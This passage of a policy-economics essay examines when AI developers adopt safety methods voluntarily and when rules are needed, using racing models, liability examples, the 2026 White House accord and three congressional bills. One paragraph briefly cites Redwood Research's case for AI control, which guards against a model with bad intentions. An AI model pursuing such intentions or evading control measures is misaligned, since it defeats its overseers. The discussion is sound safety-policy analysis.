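Fudenberg and Koh's prediction differs from those of *Notes on risk compensation* and the game of Stafford and colleagues, in which better safety could increase the danger. One reason is that Fudenberg and Koh's racing firms are already going as fast as they can, so they cannot respond to better safety by taking more risk. The same is true of a lone lab at its upper limit on capability.

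When g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, firms that pace develop 60% faster without adding risk, because they stay on the threshold, where the hazard is zero. In Trammell's model, every increase in capability adds some risk, however much safety work people have done. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, research creates new capability that firms can use safely, and crossing the threshold risks the profits from all future safe growth.

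This reasoning takes the speed of safety research as given, so it doesn't show whether firms would pay for that research. It also requires firms to know where the threshold is. If both place it slightly too high and pace themselves by that estimate, then with a constant hazard of 0.04 a year they would face a 33% chance of disaster over ten years, the same as if they had raced.

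## What developers adopt voluntarily and what needs rules

Firms pay for a safety method when it benefits them more than it costs. The benefit can be extra sales, fewer accidents or smaller legal claims. Benefits to other people affect the decision only if the firm's owners, staff or customers care about them.

In a hypothetical example, a safety technique costs a developer $10 million a year and prevents an average of $100 million a year in harm, of which the developer would bear 5%. The developer would save $5 million, so it doesn't adopt the technique, although adoption would leave society $90 million better off. The developer would adopt it if the cost fell to $4 million, or if a performance-enhancing version brought in another $6 million from customers. But if the technique became more effective and prevented $150 million in harm, the developer would save $7.5 million, which is still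 less than the $10 million cost, so it wouldn't adopt the technique.

Effectiveness gains are therefore the most likely to need a rule. The main exception is a method that lets a developer sell a product it would otherwise hold back. Better misuse filters, for example, would do this during Anthropic's release pause. Such a method is worth as much to the developer as the product it allows the developer to sell.

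Legal liability makes the developer bear a larger share of the harm. If that share rose from 5% to 12%, the developer in the example would adopt the original technique. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that lawsuits are already a business risk. Anthropic has warned investors about unpredictable legal claims, and OpenAI faces a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

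However, a company can't pay out more than it owns. If a firm worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of harm, it bears at most a tenth of the loss. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei, who wants to keep existing liability law but says it is not enough by itself. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

### Buyers and rivals

Buyers often can't tell how safe a product is. Suppose a safe AI system costs $6 more per user to provide, and users would pay $10 more for it. If they can't identify the safe systems and think half are safe, they will pay only $5 extra for any system. The safe developer then loses $1 per user on its precautions, while a careless rival collects the same $5 without spending the $6. An auditor whom users trusted could enable the safe developer to charge the full $10 extra, making its precautions profitable.

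Recruits can have a similar effect. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. He says once a few do, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It can work only for practices recruits know about. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may exaggerate how much they care in order to get the job. He also objects that Anthropic is meanwhile drawing its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence.

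Some precautions prevent much more harm if competitors take them too. If two companies offer equally capable models and only one has a misuse filter, criminals can use the other company's model, so the filter annoys some customers and prevents little harm. A shared standard is enough if each company would keep its filter as long as the other did, but they need a rule with penalties if each would rather drop its filter whatever the other did.

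The second situation is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios uses in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But companies may want to slow down together without being in one. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to a slower pace if they expect their rivals to do the same.

### The earlier cases compared

The next table applies the private test to the earlier cases. Most of the techniques raised the safety ceiling, so they differ mainly in what else they did for the buyer.

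| Technique | Kind of progress | Private gain | Speed of adoption | Was a law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davy lamp | Cheaper and more effective than the steel mill; opened new seams | Coal from gassy seams | Hundreds in use within about a year, but rarely throughout a mine | Not for gassy seams |
| Air brakes, US passenger trains | More effective, performance-enhancing | Faster schedules, mostly kept by the buyer | A few years | No |
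| Air brakes, US freight trains | More effective, performance-enhancing | Longer trains, but shared with other railways | Most cars lacked them in 1893 | Yes |
| Blind-flying instruments | More effective, performance-enhancing | Fewer cancelled flights | A few years | Not to buy them, but the government built the beacons |
| Ground-proximity and collision warnings | More effective | Fewer crashes | Years or decades | Yes, for the whole fleet |
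| Antilock brakes | More effective, performance-enhancing | Control that drivers could feel | Over half of new US cars by 1994 | No |
| Stability control | More effective | Fewer crashes; drivers rarely notice it | 22% of new US cars after a decade | Yes, to reach every car |
| Preference training | Performance-enhancing | A chatbot people want to use | All leading AI developers took it up | No |
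| Misuse classifiers | More effective, then cheaper | Permission, in effect, to release a model | Anthropic adopted them early | Not for Anthropic |

Voluntary adoption seems to depend more on whether the buyer could keep the benefit than on the kind of progress. The same brake spread without a law on American passenger trains but not on freight trains. British passenger railways are an exception. They too would have kept most of the benefit, but Parliament had to require automatic brakes.

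The table is a biased sample. It contains techniques that eventually became common enough to study, and leaves out any that failed the private test and were never required by law. Slow adoption can also have technical causes, as it did with collision warnings.

### When cost decides and when politics does

Redwood Research describes two situations in which what a developer adopts depends largely on cost. In one, the developer shares the aims of people worried about safety but has to hurry because of a competitor. In the other, the developer doesn't share those aims, but well-informed employees can bargain for safety measures up to some total cost. In both cases, the developer adopts the measures that give the most safety for their cost, so cost reductions should spread quickly.

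When the pressure to adopt a safety measure comes from people whose beliefs or priorities differ from the developer's, such as regulators or the public, adoption depends on politics. It then matters how easy the measure is to explain, who likes it, and whether outsiders can check it. Suppose one measure costs $1 million and halves a risk, but only the developer's engineers can tell whether it works. A law may well require a different measure that costs $2 million and cuts the risk by only a quarter, because an inspector can verify it in an afternoon.

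For this reason, Redwood Research favours techniques that work even when a company is not sincerely trying to make them work. Its example is AI control, which is meant to prevent harm even if a model has bad intentions. Outsiders can test control measures more reliably than they can test whether a model's aims are good.

### Does optional research slow only careful developers?

A more pessimistic argument is that safety research can backfire if nobody has to use it. Careful developers slow down by adopting each new safeguard, which lets reckless ones that ignore it take the lead. A small lead could then grow, because faster developers attract more investment and have better AI systems to help with research.

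Safety progress can widen or narrow the gap in speed between careful and reckless developers, depending on its kind. Suppose safety work takes 20% of a careful developer's effort and 5% of a reckless one's, so they advance at 80 and 95 units a year. If only the careful developer adopts a new safeguard that takes another 10% of its effort, its speed falls to 70 and the gap grows from 15 to 25. If researchers instead halve the effort required by the safeguards both already use, the speeds rise to 90 and 97.5 and the gap shrinks to 7.5. Both developers would adopt a performance-enhancing technique, so it need not favour either.

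The argument therefore works best for safety methods that are more effective but expensive, and for research that reveals dangers only careful developers will act on. But a more effective method can still speed up a careful developer that was delaying a release because existing methods weren't good enough.

Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model shows how much of its lead a company can lose by being cautious. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. But Anthropic has stayed among the leaders despite what Amodei describes as repeated sacrifices of revenue and lead time, so caution doesn't inevitably make a company irrelevant.

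### A safety quota or a speed limit

If voluntary adoption isn't enough, a government could require developers to do more safety work or to develop AI more slowly. Gan compares the two in a model of three labs during a "takeoff", the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

At first, each lab puts 50% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. The takeoff then lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where they are judgements rather than measurements.

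In Gan's model, the danger at any moment depends on how capable the systems are, how fast they are improving and how much the labs have learned about safety. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64%. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all three labs. But being a year ahead of a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the market, relative to that rival, by 2.5.

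| Policy | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Every lab must put 25% into safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% voluntarily | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Common speed rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common speed rule, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 5.8% |

Adding the 25% safety quota to the speed rule in the last row lowers the risk further, to 4.1%.

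The quota achieves less partly because of risk compensation. Better safety makes delay less valuable, so the labs raise their research share to 75%, the most the quota allows. Under Gan's formulas, the risk would have been about 46% if they had stayed at 50%, so this increase removes roughly a quarter of the gain and leaves no computing power for customers. Labs in the model accept this because their payoff excludes customer income during the takeoff, but real companies would be much more reluctant.

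The speed rule's impressive result depends on almost stopping capability research, which stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 69. With a delay of at most a year, the risk is 47%, not much lower than with the quota. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. If the labs learned nothing about safety in the extra time, slowing down would increase the risk, because they would run dangerous systems for longer.

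The model more strongly supports the claim that a rule must cover every lab. When one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, the risk falls only 27% as much as it would if all three stopped together. Labs would also slow to the coordinated pace if they published every capability discovery immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

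The risk is also higher with more labs. With two, each puts 11% of its computing power into capability research and the risk is 53%. With four or five, each puts in 95% and the risk is 81%. This is because each lab has more rivals to take customers from and bears a smaller share of the danger it creates.

In Gan's model, every new lab has its own computing power. Gan notes that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, and also find that the industry shifts towards speed. In their model, mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public developer can help under some conditions. A mandate that drives out small firms could therefore make the race less dangerous, even though it would normally be considered bad for competition.

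### The accord, the delay and the bills

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord describes four layers of protection: internal controls on models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

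President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. Its signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official who helped negotiate binding security agreements with companies, says any government lawyer would strike both words from such an agreement. He argues that companies will move resources to safety only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as one spent on capability.

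*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by 4 December the White House's Super Intelligence Force had given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Audits would mainly spread existing methods that are cheap and easy to check. They could also help buyers recognise safer products if the results were published, but Gan points out that the accord doesn't require publication. The accord doesn't limit speed either, so in Gan's model it would not slow the race.

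Anthropic's training delay is more likely to produce effectiveness gains, because it gives the company until January to work on alignment and security. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability to safety work. The delay was still in effect in early December, but it applies only to Anthropic, which can end it at any time.

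By then, Congress was considering three serious proposals, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Main difference | Progress it would encourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards | Methods whose benefits auditors and the public can see |
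| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | Approval needed before release | Cheaper ways to pass, or more effective ones if present methods fail |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, wider liability and possible limits on how fast capability grows | More effective methods, including ones for risks before release |

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have imposed duties that varied with a developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports among these duties. The bill would also have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

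The power to block a release could do more than disclosure, because a developer that fails the test loses all the revenue from its product. Even a costly safety method can be worth buying to avoid that. If present methods can meet the government's standard, developers will look for the cheapest way to pass and have little reason to go further. If the standard is above the present safety ceiling, they can't release anything until someone raises the ceiling.

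The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, since it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which is as long as the entire takeoff in Gan's scenario.

### Arguments over mandates

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose, and that audits should be mandatory and independent. The private test supports their case where most of the harm would fall on outsiders and buyers can't see the risk.

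A law that requires a particular safety method may lock in an inferior one. A law requiring Anthropic's 2025 misuse classifiers would have made developers use almost 24% more computing power to run a model, though a stronger design soon needed only about 1% more. Legislators also have to choose the method in advance, and Redwood Research notes that company lobbying may change their choice. They can avoid much of this by requiring a result instead. The American railway law of 1893 required enough working brakes for the driver to control the train, without specifying a brake design. But measuring the chance of a rare AI disaster is much harder than checking whether a train stops.

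Mandates can also protect established companies. A $20 million audit costs 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 40% for one with $50 million. Rules that vary with company size reduce this problem, though they may miss a small company with a dangerous model.

Large companies may also influence the rules. *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) reports that critics raised this concern when more than 1,100 employees of leading labs asked the government to help slow AI development. Such influence can weaken a law as well as keep out competitors. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that a draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and argues that the draft could make it even harder to block a dangerous model.

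The third objection is that a mandate may discourage cheaper methods, which is a serious problem for a spending quota. If every lab must put 25% of its computing power into safety, a lab that finds a way to get the same protection with half as much computing power saves nothing. Developers may also hide a cheaper method if they expect regulators to respond by raising the standard.

A mandate based on results can have the opposite effect. In the example at the start of this section, the technique cost $10 million and was worth only $5 million to the developer. Cutting its cost to $8 million would not have led the developer to adopt it, so nobody had much reason to make it cheaper. If the law required the same protection but allowed any method, the developer would have to pay for protection anyway, and the cheaper version would save it $2 million a year.
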